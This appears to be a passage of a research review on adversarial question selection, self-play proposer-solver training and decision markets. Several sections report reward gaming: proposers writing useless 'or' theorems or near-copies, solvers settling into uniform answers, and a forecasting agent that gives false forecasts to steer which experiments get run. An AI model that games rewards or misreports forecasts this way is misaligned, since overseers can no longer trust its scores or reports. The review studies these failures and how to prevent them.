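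Suppose the reference forecaster is calibrated and 80% sure of each contested result, but knows only what the answerer knows about the other experiments. Her expected Brier score on a contested experiment is 0.16 and the answerer's is 0.24, so the adversary's expected reward is 0.08 for choosing a contested one and zero for choosing any other.

| Chooser | Useful information from 5 experiments | Useful information from 20 experiments |
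|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 2.0 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Adversary paid the answerer's Brier score | 0 bits | 14.6 bits |
| Adversary paid the difference from the reference | 4.9 bits | 19.4 bits |

The last row depends on a reference forecaster who knows more than the answerer and isn't colluding with the adversary. If she knows no more than the answerer, the contested experiments also score zero for the adversary, who then has no reason to prefer them to coin flips. Relative loss is therefore well suited to testing an AI system on subjects that experts understand, but much less useful for research on questions that nobody can answer yet.

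Repeating each experiment could get around this. The reference forecaster sees the first result, and then she and the answerer, who has not seen it, both predict the second. If a contested experiment gives the same result every time, she will be right and the adversary will earn 0.24. Seeing one coin flip doesn't help her predict the next, so the adversary still earns nothing by choosing noise. This method requires twice as many experiments, and a faulty instrument that gives the same wrong reading twice will look like a discovery.

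### Rival theorists who agree on a test

Researchers with competing theories are natural adversaries, but they often choose their tests separately. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's post, a reader recalled a dispute about Nash equilibrium, a standard prediction of how people will play a game. Believers picked games in which it worked well, and skeptics picked games in which it failed. This led to the idea of testing the prediction on randomly selected games.

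The camps can also choose the tests together, an approach called adversarial collaboration. The Cogitate Consortium did this with two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this broadcast. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system are integrated, and its proponents look for it mainly toward the back of the brain.

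Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in February 2023 in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results more than two years later in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, co-wrote both papers.

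The two camps and a theory-neutral group agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people with three different methods, and that neither theory's central prediction fully held up. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the recordings did not show one. The same sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, so insensitive instruments don't explain the absence. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the brain, which the recordings did not show either.

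When rival camps choose an experiment together, they rule out the easiest choices. A result that both theories predict can't separate them, and neither camp has a reason to test for a result that neither theory predicts. Each camp can also object to a test that misrepresents its theory. But this may let a camp keep its most vulnerable claims out of the experiment, and a test that separates two theories can miss a flaw they share, as Cang's smooth curves did.

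Agreeing in advance didn't end the argument either. The consortium declined to name a winner, and proponents of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. But they could no longer dispute which predictions the experiment was meant to test. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

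### Automated attempts at refutation

An adversarial collaboration takes years, but AI agents can design and run statistical tests in minutes. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that starts with a hypothesis someone else supplies, such as the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signaling protein. One agent designs a test, a language model checks that it is relevant, and another agent runs it.

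The agents try to refute the null hypothesis, which here is that the gene has no such effect, although the name suggests that they try to refute the original hypothesis. Each test looks for something that should be absent if the null hypothesis is true, such as a correlation between the gene's activity and that of related genes. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore supports the original claim, while failing to reject it leaves the claim unproven.

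An agent that can run test after test will eventually find a favorable result by luck. POPPER limits this risk by converting each test's p-value into a number called an e-value:

$$e_i=\kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (or tends to be higher), so the e-value averages at most 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values as it goes. Under the null hypothesis, the product also averages at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product reaches 10 and still keep its false positive rate at or below 10%.

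In the ZAP70 example, the first test found nothing (p = 1) and cut the running product to 0.5. The second, with a p-value of 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth raised the product to 30.78, well past the threshold.

The guarantee requires that the design agent not look at the data before choosing a test. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables and the results of earlier tests, but none of the unused data. This separates choosing the test from seeing its answer, even though the same underlying language model may do both.

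Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. They also measured the system's power, the share of true hypotheses it confirmed.

| Version | False positives on three sets of hypotheses | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | Not comparable, because of the errors |

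The mathematical protection against false positives did not apply to the version without the relevance check, because it requires each test to follow logically from the null hypothesis. An irrelevant test can give a tiny p-value and still reveal nothing about the claim. Even the full system relies on a language model to judge relevance, and that model rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters. When a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the system, the false positive rate reached 78% on one set.

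Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists did about as well as POPPER on one of the gene tasks but took nearly ten times as long. The sample was too small to show that the experts and POPPER were equally accurate. Huang and colleagues found that the most common causes of POPPER's failures were misread p-values (36%) and ineffective test designs (28%).

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites POPPER in arguing that researchers who use AI agents to analyze existing data should have the agents search for ways their claims could fail. Thorough attempts at refutation used to take too long to require routinely, but agents have made them faster. But an agent that works for the person making the claim still has a reason to choose tests the claim is likely to pass. An outside adversary, or a proposer trained with a reward for finding failures, wouldn't have that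 reason.

### Scores on questions chosen for their difficulty

The answerer's score on a uniform draw estimates its average performance over the pool, while its score on an adversary's selection shows how it does where it is weakest. The invented agent's expected Brier score is 0.096 on 20 uniformly drawn experiments and about 0.243 on the 20 that an adversary rewarded by Brier score would choose.

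Benchmark designers make a similar selection when they keep the questions that AI models get wrong. Suppose a model randomly misses 3% of easy questions, or about 300 out of 10,000. If a designer builds a test from those 300, the model's original answers score zero, but it would get about 97% if it tried again. The apparent improvement would come entirely from selecting questions it happened to miss. Other models would also have an unfair advantage over it if the designer counted its original answers.

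## Training and rewarding a separate question proposer

In proposer-solver training, the proposer can adjust its questions as the solver improves, so researchers use this method mainly to train solvers rather than to rank them. But a proposer in training finds weaknesses in its reward that people running a tournament or an exchange might never notice.

### The proposer-solver loop

The method is called asymmetric self-play, and it began with simple simulated worlds. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it. She might open a door and switch off a light, after which Bob has to undo what she did or, if the world resets, repeat it. Leaving out a scaling constant, Alice's reward is

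$$\max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times that Alice and Bob take. She earns more when Bob is slow, but her own time counts against her, so she does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. When the world resets, she also can't set an impossible task, because she has just completed it herself.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared a trained Alice with one that moved at random along a corridor of 25 positions. The random tasks helped Bob at first but later limited its progress, because they never took it far enough along the corridor.

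*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to train language models on short Python programs. One model plays both roles, and each round has six steps.

1. **Propose.** The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input for it.
2. **Check.** The system runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use packages that could do damage, or give different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the correct answer.
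3. **Attempt.** The solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. It makes several attempts.
4. **Verify.** Python compares each prediction with the correct answer.
5. **Reward.** The solver earns 1 for each correct prediction. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate, $s$, which determines the proposer's reward.
6. **Update.** Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded questions and answers more likely, and the next round begins.

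Other versions of the task ask the solver to find an input that gives a certain output, or to reconstruct a program from examples. In all of them, the proposer chooses the question, but Python determines whether the answer is correct.

The check in step 2 is a gate, meaning a question must pass it before any model trains on the question or receives a score for it. Zhao and colleagues limited the check to two runs to save computing time, and left programs with random outputs for later work.

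Training started with only one supplied example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6.

### What different rewards encourage

The proposer's reward in Absolute Zero is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

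The proposer gets no reward if the solver's attempts at a question are all correct or all wrong. Otherwise, it gets more reward for harder questions, but a very hard question may produce no correct attempts and so get no reward. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. This is highest when $p$ is about 26% with eight attempts, and about 17% with 16 attempts. The number of attempts therefore affects how difficult the questions become.

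*R-Zero* (2025) instead pays the proposer most when the solver is evenly split:

$$r = 1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|.$$

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains that R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so $s$ is the share of attempts that agree with that answer rather than a true solve rate. R-Zero can therefore work on questions that no program can check. It improved one 4-billion-parameter model by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning.

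An even split between success and failure is a good target because many training methods compare a solver's attempts at the same question, so the solver learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) gives the probability of this as $p^n+(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate and $n$ is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the probability is under 1% when the solver succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds one time in 20.

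But aiming for an even split didn't help when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried it in Absolute Zero. They replaced $1-s$ with the R-Zero formula, measured against the true answers, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They concluded that R-Zero's gains probably come from its other components. They tested one training system with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the small drop doesn't show that an even split is a bad target elsewhere.

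A more serious problem is that a solve rate can't distinguish a difficult question from a coin flip. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) had dealt with a related problem in mazes, where a proposer places the obstacles and a solver has to reach a goal. Obstacles placed at random rarely form a real maze, while a proposer rewarded only when the solver fails can wall off the goal.

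Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver and pays the proposer the difference between the two solvers' results, called regret:

$$r = U(\text{second solver}) - U(\text{first solver}).$$

If the goal is unreachable, both solvers fail and the proposer gets no reward. It is rewarded only for mazes that the second solver can solve and the first can't. This is the same idea as rewarding an adversary for losses that a reference forecaster could have avoided.

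The invented pool of 100 experiments shows how the rewards differ. Suppose the agent attempts each question many times and gives each answer as often as its confidence implies, so it gives its preferred answer to a contested question in 60% of attempts. Suppose also the second solver is 80% sure of the contested results and knows no more than the agent about the others. The average rewards are as follows.

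| Proposer's reward | Routine | Contested | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-s$, as in Absolute Zero | 0.095 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Even split, as in R-Zero | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Regret, as in PAIRED | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Both solve-rate formulas score noise higher than the contested experiments, R-Zero's by a wide margin. Regret correctly scores the contested experiments higher, but only because the second solver has more information.

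To steady the reward, Dennis and colleagues measured regret as the second solver's best score minus the first solver's average, but this can reward the proposer for questions on which both solvers are only guessing. If each solver guessed a coin flip four times, the second would have a 15 in 16 chance of being right at least once, while the first would average one half. The proposer would therefore earn about 0.44 on average. Comparing the two solvers' averages avoids this.

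### Difficult questions that don't help

Even when every question has a definite answer, a proposer can learn to write questions that are hard for no useful reason. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in a training run much longer than earlier ones. Their solver tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier related one for practice. The proposer earned $1-s$ for each practice theorem, or nothing if all eight attempts to prove it failed or it was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

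With only this reward, the proposer eventually wrote long theorems whose conclusions were alternatives joined by "or". Such theorems made up more than 80% of its output but less than 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. An "or" statement is true if any part of it is true, so adding parts can make a theorem more confusing without making it false. The solver had more provable theorems to practice on than before, but they didn't help it prove more of the targets.

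Bailey and colleagues added a third role, the Guide, as a remedy. The Guide is a copy of the original model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is $1-s$ multiplied by that score. With the Guide, the proposer's theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form.

The effect on the solver was smaller. Bailey and colleagues project that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems seems to matter more. When they removed both this and the Guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning and no proposer.

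A proposer that never learned was better than none, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote. The full system did best, and its 7-billion-parameter solver eventually proved more of the targets than a model almost 100 times larger that had four attempts at each.

The Guide also depended on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long test run, identified what was wrong with them, and told the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those faults.

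*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for a question's likely effect on the solver's learning. It needs a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at. The gradient of a model's error on a problem shows which small changes to the model's parameters would affect that error most. Call the gradient for the proposed question $g$ and the gradient for the reference problems $g_{\text{ref}}$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the question lowers the error on the reference problems by about $\eta\, g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$. Since this also grows with the length of $g$, CompassPlay uses only the angle between the two:

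$$r = \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The reward is close to 1 if learning to answer the question would change the solver in almost the same way as learning to solve the reference problems. Only questions with $0<s<1$ qualify.

In coding self-play, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, this reward beat Absolute Zero's.

| Proposer's reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
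|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| $1-s$ | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is less certain than the coding gain of 1.5, because CompassPlay's mathematics results varied by almost three points across its three runs. At 69 GPU-hours, its lead was only about one point on coding and less on mathematics. The first row is from a single run, but it suggests that rewarding difficulty helped with coding and had no effect on mathematics.

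A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of questions and measures how much the copy improves. The CompassPlay paper reports one run of SOAR, rebuilt with some changes. The run took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower accuracy than CompassPlay, which took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps.

The proposer learned to exploit this reward too. In a version for theorem proving, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. The easiest way to write a question that trains the solver in the same direction as that proof is to copy the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of the qualifying questions were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced this to under 0.5%. The corrected version proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the $1-s$ reward, and reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time.

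Anyone who uses this reward must choose the reference problems, so a person again partly chooses the questions. Choosing reference problems is easier when training a solver in known skills than when looking for discoveries, where nobody has reference answers.

### Checking questions before using them

None of these rewards ensures that a question has a correct answer. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that the share of R-Zero's questions that were invalid grew over five rounds of training. R-Zero's filter keeps questions on which between 30% and 80% of the solver's attempts agree, but it increased the share of invalid questions in the training data. A badly posed question tends to produce scattered answers, so it can easily look like a usefully difficult one.

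To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained a solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, then repeated the training with those 507 repaired and the rest unchanged. The comparison showed that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. They also found that BLEU, a measure of shared wording, treated some mathematically equivalent questions as different, so a check for repeated questions can miss one that has been reworded.

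Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, check questions against their sources. Their proposer starts with a known answer, such as a person's name, searches an archive of Wikipedia pages, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver first receives the documents that the proposer found and tries to answer without searching. If it fails, the system discards the question. The solver then tries the accepted questions by searching for itself, and the proposer earns $1-s$. The proposer earns the full reward even if every attempt fails, since the check has already indicated that the question has an answer.

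| Check | Single-fact questions | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The scores are the trained solver's averages on standard benchmarks. Lu and colleagues added the unrelated documents because the proposer could pass the simpler check with a question that made sense only to someone holding the documents it had found. If it had found five biographies, for example, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" With other people's pages mixed in, such a question is more likely to fail. But seven unrelated documents confused the solver during the check, and the benefit disappeared on the harder benchmarks. A check can be too strict, especially if a fallible model runs it.

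Liu and colleagues returned to Alice's method and required the proposer to complete its own task. Their proposer explores a simulated house, science laboratory or set of phone apps, announces a task and carries it out. The system records the final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches the same one. On the phone apps, a solver trained this way completed 59.7% of test tasks, close to the 62.7% for a solver trained on tasks people wrote.

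Their proposer also earns a bonus for each intermediate step it records, so it could earn more by recording the same step twice. To prevent this, another rule removes steps with the same result and similar descriptions.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, build the gate into the reward. Their proposer writes optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, and standard optimization software tries to solve them. The reward is the product of three factors. The first is zero if the software finds no best solution, and the second is lower if the proposer's own code gives the wrong answer. The third measures the problem's structure, such as how many constraints share variables. Jiang and colleagues report that this reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

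### Training with and without a gate

*Survive or Collapse*, by Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), is the most direct comparison of gates and rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, using a loop like Absolute Zero's, and varied three things.

The gate either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted everything the system could read. The solver earned reward for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same question. The proposer earned $1-s$, with $s$ measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

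They repeated the experiment on a controlled version of the task, which uses a small invented language that the model had never seen. The language has 15 operators, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, so outputs can't be ambiguous or change.

| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's $s$ measured against | Coding accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Truth | Truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
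| On | Agreement | Truth | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Truth | Its own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Truth | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Its own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On the coding task, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it fell below 0.01. The gate mattered far more than the reward. Even a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were true reached 0.67 when its questions had passed the gate.

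Without the gate, training went wrong in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not the answer was right. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was almost perfect and its accuracy almost zero. Pu and colleagues also found that bad questions earned higher rewards than good ones, because agreeing is easiest on ambiguous questions.

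When the solver was rewarded for correct answers, the problem was with the questions. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as the arbitrary order in which Python stores a set. The recorded answer to such a program is partly accidental, so rewarding the solver for matching it teaches the solver nothing.

The twin task supports this explanation. Its programs can't have accidental outputs, and the solvers rewarded for the truth stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. The twin task is weaker evidence that the gate helps a solver learn. Each accuracy comes from 150 test questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the rise from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63 could be partly luck.

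With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the coding run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the proposer's own claim. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to a proposer with access to the truth writing cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle into a uniform answer.

The paradox is based on the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the truthful proposer ended higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18. It is safer to conclude that giving the proposer the truth doesn't protect a solver that is rewarded for something else.

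Pu and colleagues then let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the failing programs through the gate, using the version in which neither reward had access to the truth.

| Leak rate $\varepsilon$ | Coding accuracy late in training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.674 |
| 0.05 | 0.668 |
| 0.20 | 0.651 |
| 0.40 | 0.004 |

Problems appeared well before accuracy fell. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training questions had already jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. The average score on a broader test that mixed several tasks changed too late to reveal the collapse. At a leak rate of 0.40, it was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

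In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then let it leak at 0.05. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a gate that stayed strict. The same leak caused a much smaller loss when it was present from the start. Late leaks may be worse, or single runs may vary a great deal, but in either case a leak of 0.05 is not clearly safe.

The share of bad questions that the solver sees depends on how many proposals are valid, as well as on the leak rate. With a leak rate of 0.05, about 5% of the admitted questions are bad if half of the proposals are valid, but 31% are bad if only a tenth are valid. If the proposer drifts toward invalid questions, the solver therefore sees a larger share of bad ones even though the gate hasn't changed. This may be why self-play is so sensitive, while another study that Pu and colleagues cite found that training on a fixed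 set of tasks can tolerate wrong verdicts on up to 15% of answers.

A strict gate kept training stable, but the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's questions entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the questions already there. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside or planning the sequence of questions better. Bailey and colleagues' long "or" theorems also suggest that a gate isn't enough, since they were valid questions that a validity gate would have let through.

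### When each check is an experiment

The two-run check carries over to experiments, where it can catch noise. If each run of an experiment gives a "yes" with probability $q$, all of $k$ runs agree with probability

$$q^k+(1-q)^k.$$

A coin flip gives the same result in all $k$ runs with probability $2^{1-k}$, so it passes a two-run check half the time and a five-run check one time in 16. Random yes-or-no results are the hardest to detect this way. A program that prints a random number from 1 to 100 would pass a two-run check only 1% of the time, so a laboratory can make its check stronger by comparing detailed measurements instead of yes-or-no results.

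But real experiments don't repeat perfectly either. Suppose an effect is real and each run detects it correctly 90% of the time.

| Rule | Coin flip passes | Real effect passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 runs agree | 50% | 82% |
| 3 of 3 runs agree | 25% | 73% |
| 5 of 5 runs agree | 6% | 59% |
| At least 4 of 5 runs agree | 38% | 92% |

A strict rule that rejects no real effects in Python would reject two-fifths of them here. Whoever sets the rule has to decide whether it is worse to reject a real effect or to accept noise, and the right answer depends on how many of the proposals are noise.

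The resources needed for the check make a larger difference. The system reruns a short program in a fraction of a second, before the solver starts work. In a laboratory, the first run of the check is already the experiment, so the gate can't identify a worthless experiment without the lab spending the time and money to run it.

In the invented pool, suppose a proposer has narrowed the list to the 20 contested experiments and the five coin flips, and that the contested results repeat perfectly. Running each experiment once takes 25 runs and gives all 19.4 bits of useful information. A gate that repeats each experiment up to five times, stopping at the first disagreement, takes about 114 runs. Most of those go to the contested experiments, because their repeats never disagree. With only 25 runs available, the gate would get through five or six experiments and provide about 4.2 bits. For a list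 with this little noise, it would be better to run everything once and accept the five runs wasted on coin flips.

The calculation changes if the proposer's reward favors noise, because the proposer will then fill the list with coin flips. Suppose the organizer repeats a random one in five experiments, which adds 0.2 runs per experiment instead of the one run added by repeating them all, and the proposer loses a deposit if the two results differ. Someone who proposes a coin flip then has a 10% chance of losing the deposit, so by the rule for stakes in prediction markets, the deposit must be more than nine times the reward to deter coin flips. However, someone who proposes a real effect that each run detects 90% of the time would lose the deposit in 3.6% of cases. With a deposit of nine times the reward, this would take away about a third of their expected earnings.

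The order of events also needs more care than in a programming loop, because the results of the check are the answer, and the answerer has to give its forecast before anyone reveals them. If the forecast counts only when the runs agree, the organizer should ask for the probability of "yes" given that they agree. An answerer who thinks each independent run has a 70% chance of "yes" should then forecast about 84% for two runs, because two "yes" results are much more likely than two "no" results.

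Requiring the proposer to demonstrate its own task, as Alice does, works well for training an agent or testing it on known results. It is of little use for new research, because a proposer that has run the experiment has already made the discovery. A designer could still require a demonstration of the method on a known sample, which would show that the equipment works but not reveal the new result.

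Repeating experiments also fails to catch some useless ones. An AI experiment rerun with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, will give identical results even if another seed would reverse them, so the second run should use a new seed. A question can also have a stable answer that teaches nothing, such as whether the last digit of a scrambled code is odd or even. It passes any number of runs, and a guessing solver gets it right half the time, so R-Zero's formula would give the proposer the maximum reward. Only a reward or gate based on what the solver could learn from the question would exclude it.

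## Keeping forecasts from steering which experiment is run

The answerer can influence which experiments are run by misreporting its forecasts if the chooser reads them before choosing. The chooser has a reason to read them, since they are an obvious guide to which experiments are worth running. Forecasts are scored only for experiments that are run, so the answerer isn't penalized for lying about the others. The separation then fails even though the two sides never cooperate.

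Suppose an organizer collects the invented agent's forecasts for all 100 experiments and, to find the uncertain ones, runs the 20 with forecasts closest to 50%. If the agent is honest, these will be the five coin flips and 15 of the contested experiments, and its expected Brier score will be about 0.243. But it can instead claim to be 99% sure of every contested experiment and every coin flip, and report its true 95% on the routine ones. The routine experiments now look the most uncertain, so the organizer runs 20 of them. The agent's expected score is 0.0475, the same as when it chose its own experiments, and nobody tests its 25 false forecasts.

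### Decision markets

Economists ran into this problem with decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market has a separate prediction market for each option, in which traders forecast what will happen if the decision maker takes it. The decision maker reads the final forecasts before choosing. Hanson suggested canceling the markets on the options not taken and settling the remaining one as usual. Traders in a decision market can therefore affect which questions get an answer, unlike traders on an ordinary exchange.

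Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The last expert to enter the market agrees with the market's forecast for wind but thinks the one for solar is much too high.

| Option | Market's chance of profit | Expert's belief | Expert's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

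The company pays the expert for improving on the market's forecast. It scores each forecast as one minus Brier's original two-part score, so higher is better. If she corrects a forecast of $r$ to her belief $q$, she earns $2(r-q)^2$ on average.

If she tells the truth, the company invests in wind. She earns 0 because she didn't change the forecast for wind, and her valuable information about solar goes unpaid. If she claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and she expects to earn $2(2/3-1/3)^2 = 2/9$. Any forecast for wind below 1/3 has the same effect.

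Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm noticed the same problem with a single expert in 2010. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, adapt their example to the Brier score. One option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. If the expert reports this honestly, the decision maker chooses the first option and her expected score is 0.25. If she says the first option succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker chooses the second, and her expected score improves to 0.1875 because that option's result is easier to predict.

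Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula can't fix this as long as the decision maker always takes the best-looking option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that their result covers every symmetric rule, which treats all outcomes alike instead of favoring those the decision maker wants. No symmetric rule can guarantee that a lone expert does best by describing the best option honestly and letting the decision maker take it.

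### Giving every option a chance

A selection rule has full support if every option has a probability above zero, whatever the forecasts are. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if its selection rule has full support. Strict properness also requires that a forecast's expected score not depend on how likely the decision maker is to choose each option.

To prove this, suppose that after certain forecasts the company would never invest in solar. Take two experts who agree about everything except solar. Any given report earns both the same expected score, because nobody will see how solar turns out. The same report must therefore be best for both, even though it can't match what both believe about solar.

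The requirement is slightly weaker when only one expert makes a forecast. The rule may then exclude some options after certain exceptional forecasts, but a tiny change to any of those forecasts can make every option possible again. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

Randomizing isn't enough by itself, because the expert can still gain by making her favorite option more likely. The remedy is to divide the score by the probability of the option that the company took. Write $\pi_a$ for the probability of taking option $a$ and $S_a$ for the expert's expected score if the company takes it. Her overall expected score is then

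$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{S_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a S_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same total as if the company could try every option and score her on all of them. She can still change the company's decision, but she no longer gains anything by doing so.

| Expert's report | Always take the best-looking option | Randomize and divide by the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 2/9 |
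| Wind has no chance | 2/9 | 2/9 − 8/25, about −0.10 |

With the remedy, the expert earns 2/9 by telling the truth, because the expert now gets credit for correcting the solar forecast even when the company is likely to choose wind. By lying, the expert earns the same 2/9 for solar but loses $2(2/5)^2 = 8/25$ for making a correct wind forecast wrong.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are unlikely to be graded, unless those questions count for correspondingly more. The forecasters don't need to know the probabilities in advance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that they only have to trust that every option has a chance of being chosen. The company can read the final forecasts before it sets the probabilities, as long as it knows the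 exact probabilities when it draws.

### What small probabilities cost

A company that trusts its experts will want to take the best-looking option nearly every time. Suppose it does so 95% of the time and multiplies the score by 20 when it takes the other option. After an honest report, the expert earns nothing in the 95% of cases where the company chooses wind. In the 5% where it chooses solar, she gains 13.3 if solar loses money and loses 13.3 if it makes a profit. Her average is still 2/9, but the standard deviation is about 3.

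The theory assumes that she cares only about her average payoff. A person with bills to pay may refuse such a gamble, or demand a large fee to accept it. An AI model trained over many rounds fits this assumption better, but Hudson warns that tiny probabilities then require enormous amounts of training data.

Someone also has to guarantee the large payments. Wang and Pfeiffer replace the scores with shares that pay $1/\pi_a$ if the company takes option $a$ and the predicted outcome happens. A share in an option with a 5% chance of being taken therefore pays $20. If the outcome has a 60% chance of happening when the option is taken, the share is worth 60 cents on average, but it pays nothing 97% of the time.

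Traders who can't sell short can lose only what they paid. The market's creator carries the open-ended risk instead, because traders can buy any number of shares in an unlikely option and no fixed reserve is sure to cover the payout. If traders may only sell short, the creator's losses have a known limit and the traders carry the open-ended risk. Wang and Pfeiffer also suggest bringing in outside insurers. In a later paper, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), they trained simulated agents with strictly proper decision scores, and the agents learned to combine the information each held into decisions.

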